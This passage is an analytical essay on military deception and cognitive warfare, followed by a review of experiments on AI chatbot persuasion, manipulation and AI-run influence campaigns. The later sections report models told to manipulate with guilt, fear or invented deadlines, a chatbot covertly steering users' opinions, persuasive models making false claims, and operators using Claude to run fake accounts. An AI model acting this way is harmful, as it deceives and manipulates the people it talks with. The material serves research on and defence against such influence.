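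China used all three in 2016, after an international tribunal ruled against it in a dispute with the Philippines over the South China Sea. Official media called the case a farce, Chinese bombers patrolled the area, and China's ambassador in Washington argued that the arbitration would undermine international law. China Brief credits Beijing with some success in preventing a consensus behind the ruling. But governments that trade heavily with China already had reason to keep quiet.

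These textbooks are evidence of what Chinese officers learn, which may differ from what they do. Mattis also warns against treating the three warfares as the whole of Chinese influence work. The army belongs to the Communist Party, whose propaganda, foreign affairs and intelligence organisations do much of that work and have far more reach abroad than the army does.

### From the commander's mind to everyone's

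Chinese writers later developed a broader idea, "cognitive domain operations". *Cognitive Domain Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2019) traces it to a 2001 US Defense Department report that placed a cognitive domain beside the physical and information domains. In 2005 Chinese authors were writing about how commanders think in wartime. Between 2013 and 2016 they worried that the United States was using social media to bring down governments and might do the same to theirs. They then began to write about influencing foreign populations in peacetime.

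The goals also became more ambitious. Zeng Huafeng, a leading Chinese theorist, writes of winning "mind superiority" by such means as changing the ideology of a country's elites and cutting its people off from their historical memory. A general who wants an enemy reserve to move can find out within days whether it has, but it is hard to say how long it should take to cut a nation off from its historical memory, or how anyone would check whether the effort had worked.

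Some of the Chinese work is more practical. In 2017 a student at a Chinese military institute explained how to make posts on a popular Taiwanese bulletin board sound local. Taiwan's government accused China of interfering in its local elections in November 2018, in which the ruling party did badly. But the same party won the presidency easily in January 2020. Anyone who cites the 2018 result as evidence that Chinese influence works should also count the 2020 result against it.

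NATO's own concept of cognitive warfare, approved in 2025, defines it as "the fight for cognitive superiority", according to Small Wars Journal's *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (2026). Krewson, who designed the concept, writes in *The Brain Is Both the Target and the Weapon* (2025) that this fight can use any means, in any domain and at any stage of a rivalry, and that its targets include machines as well as people.

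Chinese strategists borrowed an American term and feared an American programme, and NATO now cites China as a reason to prepare. Each side has taken the other's interest as a sign that the subject is important, but that interest isn't evidence that the methods work.

### A concept too broad to test

*Cognitive Warfare*, a 2025 research report from NATO's chief scientist that does not represent the alliance's official position, says that cognitive warfare, unlike older kinds of influence, does not need a specific audience or objective. Nor do the people waging it need to know what behaviour will result. This reverses Dudley Clarke's rule that a planner should start with what he wants the enemy to do. A planner with no intended result can't tell if his operation has failed.

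General confusion can be a reasonable aim, but it is still a specific one, and you can check whether it worked. After someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, Russia put out dozens of conflicting explanations, apparently to make the truth seem unknowable. Almost 30 countries expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats and intelligence officers within weeks, so whatever doubt the stories created did not prevent the response.

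It is also hard to say what counts as cognitive warfare. In an example from Small Wars Journal, bombing a bridge counts if the commander's aim is to show the population that their government cannot protect them, but not if the aim is to cut a supply route, so an observer who sees only the explosion could not classify it. Valantin and Lollia (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare*, stretch the term to cover both a militia's filming of a captured ship and Donald Trump's conduct in domestic politics. *There Is No Need For A Cognitive Domain* argues that cognitive warfare is too closely tied to fighting on land, at sea and elsewhere to be a domain of its own.

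A broad label can still help organise training and budgets, but it encourages weak claims about causes. Krewson's main example is the chemical attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, in August 2013. President Barack Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line", Russian media cast doubt on who was responsible, and Washington then dropped its planned strikes in favour of a deal brokered by Russia. Krewson treats this as one of the clearest successes of cognitive warfare. But the American government publicly blamed the Syrian government for the attack, so it had not accepted the Russian story. The British parliament had voted against joining the strikes, many Americans remembered the false claims that led to the Iraq war, and the deal promised to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Russian messaging may have added to the public's doubts, but these other reasons can explain the outcome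 without it.

A Small Wars Journal article that supports the NATO concept concedes that the evidence for influence operations of every kind is thin. The fairest test is whether particular operations worked, whatever they were called.

### Missiles on parade

Throughout the 1960s the Soviet Union paraded fake intercontinental missiles through Moscow. King writes that their nose cones were larger than any real ones, which suggested heavier warheads, and that the Soviets planted other evidence to support this impression. The GR-1 that crossed Red Square in 1965 was a dummy from a project the Soviets had abandoned the year before.

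Foreign military attachés came to see the parades, and NATO gave the GR-1 the code name Scrag. King says the displays misled the West about Soviet technology, but the code name is evidence only that analysts had noticed the missile. To show that the parades fooled them and that this mattered, you would need an intelligence estimate that relied on the parades and a decision that relied on that estimate.

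American estimates of Soviet missile numbers do not fit the idea that Soviet exaggeration succeeded. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been boasting about his missiles for years when, in September 1961, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 intercontinental missile launchers. Satellites had by then begun to photograph the Soviet Union. Later in the decade, American forecasts of how many launchers the Soviets would build were generally too low.

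The fakes in the parades may have misled analysts about the size of the missiles even while the count stayed roughly right, because a satellite can count launchers much more easily than it can estimate a warhead's weight. Jones's lemma implies that a deceiver has the best chance when the target has only one channel of information.

It is also unclear what Moscow wanted the West to do. An enemy who thinks you are stronger may become more careful, or he may build more missiles. Thomas, the American analyst of reflexive control, says the aim was to make Western scientists waste time and money trying to copy technology that did not exist. Records of such a project would be good evidence that the deception worked. Without them, the attempt to deceive the West with mock missiles is well documented, but its result is unknown.

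A weapon on display can also affect decisions without deceiving anyone. In 2011 China deployed the DF-21D, a missile meant to hit aircraft carriers. Mattis notes that, as far as the public knew, China had never tested it against a moving target at sea. An American planner could know this and still reasonably keep carriers out of range if the missile had even a modest chance of working, because a carrier costs billions of dollars and has thousands of people on board.

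### Nuclear threats and arms for Ukraine

Russia has repeatedly warned since 2022 that Western help for Ukraine could lead to escalation, including the use of nuclear weapons. Western governments sent the help anyway, but in stages. The first American long-range rocket launchers arrived in June 2022, and Washington promised tanks in January 2023. The first F-16 fighters reached Ukraine in the summer of 2024, and Washington let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia that November.

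The commentator Wadenstrom sees Russia's threats as reflexive control. They changed what the Biden administration thought might follow from sending each weapon, without persuading it that Russia was in the right. That was enough for the administration to choose for itself to send less, or to send weapons later and with restrictions. This is close to what Ionov called pressure, and it requires no false information.

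The alternative explanation is that governments were weighing a risk that would have existed even if Russia had made no threats. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads. Suppose a government thinks that sending a weapon now, instead of in six months, adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war. It might wait even though it is 99.9% sure that sending the weapon now would not cause one. On this view, the warheads explain the delay, and the threats mattered only if they raised governments' estimates of the risk.

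Both accounts predict slow deliveries in small steps. In the first, Russia gained months of delay through its threats, while in the second, governments moved gradually to learn which steps were dangerous. Both can be true, since a threat is some evidence of what the person making it may do. Risk estimates written before and after a particular threat would help to tell the two accounts apart. Comparing different weapons helps less, because Russia objected to most of the important ones, leaving few deliveries without a threat to compare.

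Other delays had little to do with nuclear weapons. Ukrainian crews had to learn to use the equipment, and Western stocks were limited. *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (Renz, 2023) recounts that some American intelligence officials expected Kyiv to fall within days of the invasion. A government that expects a country to collapse that quickly has little reason to send it heavy weapons. The American senator Angus King implied that more accurate estimates would have brought more help sooner, but Renz thinks this is difficult to verify in hindsight.

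That overestimate of Russia may not have required Russian deception either. Western politicians had largely ignored the Russian army until it seized Crimea in 2014. Renz argues that they then overcorrected and, despite specialists' warnings, came to see Moscow as an almost mystically gifted strategist. This exaggerated picture of Russia's strength, which Westerners had mostly created themselves, served Russia well in early 2022.

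By the end of 2024 Western governments had crossed many of Russia's stated limits without a nuclear response. This suggests that the threats were partly bluff, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because Russia chooses which threat to carry out, just as Egypt chose which of its mobilisations would lead to an attack.

In *Russia's Drone Machinations* (August 2026), Abbott argues that Russia flies drones over NATO countries from civilian-marked tankers, partly to distort the alliance's decisions. Abbott cites at least 39 drone incidents in September and October 2025. Most incursions happen near the land border with the war, where observers widely regard them as spillover, but Abbott treats the launches from ships as deliberate.

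Even if Russia did launch those drones, reconnaissance alone could explain why. NATO countries have increased air patrols and spending on drone defences, but it is doubtful that Russia wanted them to. Wadenstrom suggests that Russia might have wanted European governments to keep equipment at home instead of giving it to Ukraine. Comparing air-defence deliveries before and after the incidents could show whether governments did so. Until someone makes that comparison, the drones are evidence that NATO was put under pressure, but they don't show that Russia steered its decisions.

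### The 2016 American election

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran social media accounts under false American identities before the 2016 US presidential election. The accounts mostly favoured Donald Trump, and after he won, many people concluded that they had helped him.

Gregory Eady and colleagues published a test of this in *Nature Communications* in 2023. They used a survey that questioned about 1,500 Americans several times during the campaign, so they could compare each person's later answers with earlier ones. They linked the answers to the posts that had appeared in the same people's Twitter feeds. Using the feeds is better than asking people what they remember seeing, since hardly anyone would remember a Russian account that posed as an American one.

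The researchers found that 1% of users in the sample, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts. Exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, most of whom would have voted for Trump anyway. People saw far more posts from American news organisations and politicians than from Russia. The researchers found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, political polarisation or vote choice.

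This is strong evidence against a large effect from the Twitter posts, but it can't rule out a small one. Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by about 78,000 votes in total, so Hillary Clinton would have won the election if about 39,000 of his voters in those states had chosen her instead. That is roughly 0.3% of the people who voted there. In a survey of 1,500, it would be four or five people, too few to detect reliably.

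The study also covered only Twitter. The Internet Research Agency was active on Facebook and Instagram too, and Russian military intelligence separately stole Democratic Party emails. The effects of those efforts need to be tested separately. The emails had a more plausible route to voters, because the American press covered them heavily, but it would be even harder to find a group of voters who had not been exposed to them.

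Pîrlogeanu (2026), in *The Mechanism of Cognitive Warfare*, accepts the finding but argues that persuasion is the wrong thing to measure. On this view, frequent and unpredictable threats exhaust people until their judgment suffers, whatever they believe. One example is Plauru, a Romanian village just across the Danube from a Ukrainian port that Russian drones attacked in 2023. Its residents heard their government deny that drones had landed in Romania and then, two days later, confirm finding fragments near the village.

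Laboratory studies support parts of the argument by showing that even mild stress can impair thinking if people feel unable to control it. But Pîrlogeanu acknowledges that nobody has tested the whole sequence on the populations concerned. A campaign's failure to persuade fits the exhaustion theory, but it fits equally well with the campaign having had no effect. Supporters would need to show that people more exposed to the campaign later slept worse, trusted less or made poorer decisions than similar people who were less exposed.

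Exhaustion also doesn't push people in any obvious direction. A tired voter may stay at home, support whoever promises order, or demand more weapons for Ukraine. An attacker who wants a specific one of these outcomes would have to do more than tire people out.

Fear backed by violence may work more reliably. Between 2019 and 2021, insurgents in northern Mozambique spread graphic videos and false claims that they had taken towns. Krewson writes that more than 400,000 people had fled their homes by 2020, many because of online rumours. But the insurgents were also attacking towns and killing local leaders, so a family that fled because of a false rumour may have made a reasonable guess. The rumours probably increased the flight, but they were credible because of the killings.

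### Why publics are harder than generals

In the Normandy case, one man made the decision within about two days and left an order. The later cases lack at least one of these advantages.

| Case | Who decided | When | What the influencer could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The division held near Calais, 1944 | Hitler | Within about two days | German orders and movements, through decoded messages |
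| Mock missiles, 1960s | Western analysts and defence officials | Over several years | Published budgets and statements |
| Nuclear threats since 2022 | Dozens of governments | Weapon by weapon, over years | Announced deliveries, but not the reasons for them |
| Internet Research Agency, 2016 | About 137 million voters | By election day | Likes, shares and the result, but no individual's vote |

An outcome is harder to steer when more decision-makers are involved. A deceiver who studies one general can learn how he interprets information, but a message that frightens one voter may annoy another into voting the other way. However, the influencer may need to sway only a few decision-makers. In an alliance that requires unanimity, a single reluctant government can block a decision.

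Slow effects are harder to attribute to a campaign. Few other events are likely to change a commander's mind over two days, but over two years, elections, battlefield defeats or changes in the price of gas may explain a government's policy better than a foreign campaign does. After an election, researchers can compare people who saw the messages with people who did not. A gradual loss of support for an ally has no fixed date at which to measure it, so an analyst who chooses the date can usually find a month when the data fit the theory.

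Feedback is often plentiful, but it measures attention rather than persuasion. Someone running false accounts knows within minutes how many people have shared a post, but much of that attention comes from people who already agree. The person running the accounts could easily report those figures to a superior as success.

### How Russia misled itself about Ukraine

Russia seems to have had this problem with feedback before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It had spent the previous year trying to turn Ukrainians against their government. In the last days of February, Putin made a video appeal to the Ukrainian army to overthrow the government. Russian generals contacted their Ukrainian counterparts directly, and automated accounts sent similar messages to junior officers, but the army fought the invasion.

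The clearest sign that Moscow expected to capture Kyiv quickly is the kind of troops it sent. De Kievit points to a riot policeman's bloodied vest in Bucha, near Kyiv. Riot police were travelling among the front-line troops to control crowds in the capital after its capture. The column approaching Kyiv ran into supply problems within a week, which also suggests that its planners had not prepared for a long fight.

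The same campaign included a more traditional deception that may have worked. Russia said its build-up was for exercises and drew attention to the Donbas, the eastern region where Russian-backed separatists had been fighting since 2014. Ukraine kept its best units near there, and de Kievit reports that Russian troops outnumbered the defenders around Kyiv by twelve to one. Ukraine was already fighting in the Donbas, so it might have kept those units there anyway. But even if the deception succeeded completely, it only gave Russia a good start to a plan that relied on Ukrainians not resisting.

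Wadenstrom blames corrupted feedback for the misjudgement. Soviet factory managers were rewarded for meeting their targets, so they routinely reported goods they never made, and planners relied on the false figures. Similarly, Russian units in 2022 had soldiers and working equipment on paper that they lacked in the field. The Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic intelligence agency, had spent years recruiting agents and potential collaborators in Ukraine, and was also responsible for telling the Kremlin how well this was going.

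The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Wadenstrom accepts that the exact cause is hard to establish. The intelligence officers may have flattered Putin, their agents may have exaggerated to them, or Putin may have ignored accurate reports that did not suit him. American officials who did not depend on the FSB also expected Kyiv to fall within days, so a bad forecast is not by itself a sign of corrupt reporting. The outcome was also uncertain. If Russian airborne troops had kept the runway open at Hostomel, just outside Kyiv, the first days of the war might have gone very differently.

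In 1944 the British could check their double agents' reports on how the deception was going by reading what German officers were telling each other. Moscow needed an equally independent check on its agents in Ukraine, from someone whose career did not depend on what the check found.

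## How far can AI systems change what people believe and do?

Historians of Normandy or Kherson have no record of what the target would have done if nobody had tried to deceive him. Experimenters can estimate the effect of a message by choosing at random who hears it, asking everyone the same questions, and comparing the two groups' answers. Since 2025 several teams have done this with AI chatbots and tens of thousands of people. Their results are good evidence that ten minutes with a chatbot can change a person's opinion. There is less evidence about decisions, and it comes from low-stakes ones.

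*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest of these studies. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with the model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. Their final ratings typically differed by about nine points from those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained among people who had talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

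The researchers also varied the chatbots to find out what made them persuasive.

| What the researchers changed | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, added to openly available models | 2.3 |
| The same second model, added to models that companies had already refined | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
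| Information about the person, so that the model could tailor its arguments | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

They trained the second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine, roughly level with the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. A group without much money could therefore probably build a persuasive chatbot, whatever rules the big companies set for their own chatbots.

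A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than many people had feared. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though it was probably no larger. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

### Voters before real elections

In a December 2025 *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before national elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) explains that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations moved preferences by two or three points out of 100. Trump supporters shifted almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters a little over two towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine.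 In Canada and Poland, before their 2025 elections, the shifts were about ten points. About a third of the effect remained after a month.

The American effect was probably smaller because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump. When the chatbots argued about a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which fewer people probably had fixed views, the effect was again in double figures.

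Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, which makes the chatbots look much stronger. But the people in the chatbot experiments had agreed to a conversation, and they knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out. Many people who receive a campaign's advertisements never look at them.

### From a few points to a close vote

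A three-point shift on a 100-point scale does not mean that 3% of people change their vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 23 still prefers the same candidate, and only people near the middle cross it. To estimate the effect on an election, you have to make several assumptions:

- A million people vote. They choose candidate A if their rating is below 50 and candidate B if it is above.
- Near the middle, 1% of voters sit at each point of the scale.
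- A conversation moves everyone who has it three points towards B.
- B's campaign gets a random tenth of voters to have a conversation.
- The effect lasts until election day, and A's campaign does nothing in reply.

On these assumptions, 100,000 people talk with the chatbot and 3% of them, or 3,000 voters, switch from A to B. That is 0.3% of the electorate, about the share who would have had to change sides in the three states that decided the 2016 American presidential election to reverse the result. Each switch takes one vote from A and gives it to B, so A's lead shrinks by 6,000 votes. If A would otherwise have won by 4,000 votes (50.2% to 49.8%), B now wins.

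Small changes in the assumptions reverse this result. If only a third of the shift survives until election day, 1,000 people switch and A wins. If the electorate is more divided, with 0.4% of voters at each point near the middle, 1,200 switch and A also wins. A three-point average could also hide large differences between voters. If a tenth of voters move 30 points and the rest don't move, the number who switch depends on where that tenth started.

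There is some evidence on how many votes change for each point that opinion shifts. David Rand, one of Lin's co-authors, says in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their vote, which is close to 1% per point. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found a higher rate for universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. One conversation moved opinions by the equivalent of 12 points out of 100 and votes in an imaginary ballot by 21 percentage points.

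The assumption about reach is much harder to defend, because B's campaign would have to get 100,000 people to spend about ten minutes each with a chatbot that argues for its candidate.

### AI against paid persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders who had reason to try hard. In four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. Three of the experiments measured political opinions. The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations with members of the public. The best persuaders in each group could win £1,000,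 and the debaters chose the issues and had three weeks' notice.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human. After allowing for chance, the researchers found no individual human who did better than the AI.

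The researchers then tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. These debaters then made about 50% more factual claims, but their effect on opinions rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. Restricting the AI worked better. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second. When the researchers held it to about 55 words and made it wait a minute and a half, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

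The AI's advantage may therefore be specific to typed conversation, where it can write far more than a person can. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, so the humans couldn't paste in prepared answers as a real campaigner might. A good speaker might do better in person, but these experiments did not test that.

Other comparisons with humans have been less demanding. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots, which typically wrote 614 words, with a human advocate in a 30-to-60-second video. Any difference in persuasion could therefore reflect the length and form of the message as well as the persuader's skill.

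The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed against the AI to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

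### Many claims, not all of them true

The number of factual claims in a conversation predicts how persuasive it is better than any other feature the researchers studied. In the 2025 experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Groups of humans who made more claims were also more persuasive.

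This doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuade people. Slowing the AI down changed the length and speed of its replies as well as the number of claims. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each item, or one claim in the list may happen to matter to them.

Persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Across the 2025 experiments, the checkers rated 81% of claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by about 16 points, or 26 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for a typical chatbot in the study.

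False claims don't seem to be more persuasive than true ones. When researchers told one model to make up facts, it became less accurate but no more convincing. Rand says much the same in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes probably runs out of accurate ones.

Listeners in the 2026 contest were bad at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that a persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Military deception planners tell few lies because the target may check them. Someone chatting for 15 minutes is unlikely to check 37 claims, but an intelligence analyst with a day and a staff might. Making so many claims could therefore work less well on the analyst than on the public, unless it overloads the staff, as Komov recommended.

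Tailoring has been less effective than reflexive control theory would suggest. It added only 0.4 points in the 2025 experiments. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. An earlier experiment by Matz and colleagues did find a clear advantage for messages that fitted the reader's personality, so the question isn't settled. The tailoring in the 2025 experiments also relied on a person's opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, details such as age and party, which is much less information than a model of the target's filter would contain. Any chatbot can adapt to what the person has just written, so the "untailored" conversations probably contained some tailoring too.

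Rapport doesn't explain the results well either. When the researchers slowed the AI down, people rated it as more human and found it less persuasive. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

### Getting people to act

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured what people did as well as what they thought. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, chatbots asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

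The chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by about 16 points. Signing rose most, by about 24 points, when the model could combine techniques, including helping people plan how they would act and building up from small commitments.

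Across models and strategies, the researchers found no correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it. This is limited evidence that the two effects are unrelated, because the second experiment compared only eight strategies, which all produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, so a moderate correlation would have been hard to detect. Still, the result is consistent with Dudley Clarke's experience with his Italian opponents, who believed his story but didn't move their troops the way he wanted.

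Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already supported it. The results for action therefore fit Magruder's principle. A campaign that wanted signatures, donations or a crowd in the street might do best to talk to its supporters rather than its opponents.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, studied manipulation specifically in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Everyone received one-sided information about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. One group read it on cards. Another talked with the model, which had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive. A third talked with a version that the researchers had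 told to manipulate, for example by appealing to guilt or fear, making false promises or inventing a deadline.

In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30% of its replies when told to and in 9% when not. The extra manipulation made surprisingly little difference:

- On public policy, both versions changed more beliefs than the cards and made more people willing to sign a petition, but neither version did significantly better than the other.
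- On investments, both versions also beat the cards, including at getting people to stake part of a bonus. The manipulative version was better only at strengthening views that people already held or were neutral about.
- On supplements, the manipulative version reversed the most preferences. Yet neither version made people significantly more likely to give up part of their bonus for a trial or to ask for a health adviser.

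Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, perhaps because people recognise them. The model's advantage over the cards may come more from conversation than from manipulation, since a card can't answer questions. Results differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a test on Americans may be a poor guide to how a model would affect Indians.

### Paid attention and small stakes

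The researchers paid people to take part in nearly all of these conversations. Outside an experiment, people can stop talking to a chatbot they find tiresome. Participants also heard from only one side. Even in the contest with the debaters, no participant heard both the AI and the human, so the results do not show which would win a debate. In an election, both parties could use chatbots, and their effects might largely cancel out unless one party had a better model or reached more voters.

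The stakes were also small, partly because it would be unethical to trick people into serious harm. The investments and supplements in the Google DeepMind experiments did not exist, and the most anyone could lose was a bonus of a few pounds or dollars. A minister deciding whether to send missiles to an ally faces much larger consequences and has advisers who disagree with each other. These experiments recruited members of the public or students, and none tested officials or military officers on decisions in their own field.

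Expertise might protect an official from persuasion, but the evidence for this is slight. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. These figures compare the AI with human persuaders, so they are only indirect evidence of how well an expert would resist either.

### Advice from a familiar assistant

Short experiments in which people talk once with an unfamiliar chatbot may underestimate how dangerous an AI system's influence could be. People use the same assistant for months, tell it about their work and often find that it is right. Like the double agent in Axelrod's analysis, an AI system could build trust through accurate answers on small matters, even if nobody planned it.

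*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser before giving a final answer. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed a consistently accurate adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate adviser 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. An adviser that had been right four times could persuade people to accept a false answer on the fifth question.

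People trusted the AI from the start and stopped only when they saw it make mistakes. Some of this trust was reasonable, because the questions were hard. In a trial run, people choosing between two answers got only 47% right, so they had little reason to rely on their own judgment. But in politics and war, feedback often comes too late to help, and a government may not find out for years whether it received good advice.

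Velez and colleagues tested persuasion over a longer period and found much less influence. They had 3,160 Americans use a chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of these people used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed it. By the end, their opinions had moved by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.49 points.

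The quiet version seldom had a chance to persuade anyone. It brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject come up, even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to create openings. When it raised the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users still rated it slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

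This is good evidence against one kind of slow influence, in which an assistant slips unrequested opinions into conversations about something else. It is weaker evidence about the influence of advice that people ask for. The participants in Jones's experiments wanted advice, but only on quiz questions.

An AI adviser that is usually right may have more influence than one that is friendly. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither a warm tone nor the use of personal details significantly changed how much people trusted an AI. Those who thought it competent changed their views more, while those who trusted it emotionally changed them less.

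Requests for political advice are still rare. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when about one in 10,000 American conversations with its assistant Claude included a request for a voting recommendation. But people who make such a request give the assistant a chance to influence them, which the quiet chatbot usually lacked, and an official who uses an assistant to prepare decisions may give it that chance every day.

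## Which of these methods could AI agents use at scale?

Juan Pujol, the double agent codenamed Garbo, and his British handlers invented 27 sub-agents and had to keep all their stories straight by hand. This fictional network probably helped to keep a German division away from Normandy for nine days. By 2026, according to Anthropic, an Istanbul technology company had used Anthropic's model Claude to build a platform that ran about a thousand invented people, and was selling access to it. Anthropic found no evidence that these invented people had reached any real community.

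AI agents greatly reduce the human labour that deception requires. Human planners also faced other limits, so this reduction helps with some of their methods much more than with others.

### What the recorded campaigns did

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X. The operator gave each account a political personality and used Claude to choose whether it should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but this isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind. Nothing they posted went viral, though the operator preferred long-term contact to virality.

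GoLaxy is a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to The Record, its method was to collect data from social media, build psychological profiles and have a language model write messages to suit them. Goldstein and Benson published an archive of the company's internal papers in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The papers run to 399 pages, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures, but Axios could not verify the documents, and GoLaxy denied the claims.

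Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, compared GoLaxy's internal documents with Chinese company websites and procurement records, and found that GoLaxy's false accounts were at an early stage, fully autonomous systems seemed to be mostly in testing, and most of the industry's products still relied on human operators. Such documents may also describe what a company hopes to sell rather than what it already has. Biddle (2025), in *Pentagon Document*, reported that the United States also wanted machine-learning technology for propaganda campaigns overseas.

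The best evidence on reach comes from AI companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI described others in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Both companies use the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content that stays in one community on one platform) to Category Six.

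| Campaign | What it produced or ran | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Posts praising Kenya's government | Batches of 50 posts | One |
| Chinese posts about American data centres and tariffs | Comments and images on false accounts | One |
| French advertising agency selling influence | 8,913 articles on about 70 false news sites | Two |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 false accounts | Two |
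| False news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three |
| Russian campaign promoting a supposed research institute | Posts on five platforms | Low Three |
| Russian-run propaganda in the Central African Republic | Daily radio broadcasts | Four |

Campaigns that published more did not reach more people. The French agency published in about 20 languages and got little response, while the campaign with the widest reach had a radio station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner founded in 2017. The scale measures exposure, so even a high category would not show that anyone believed the content.

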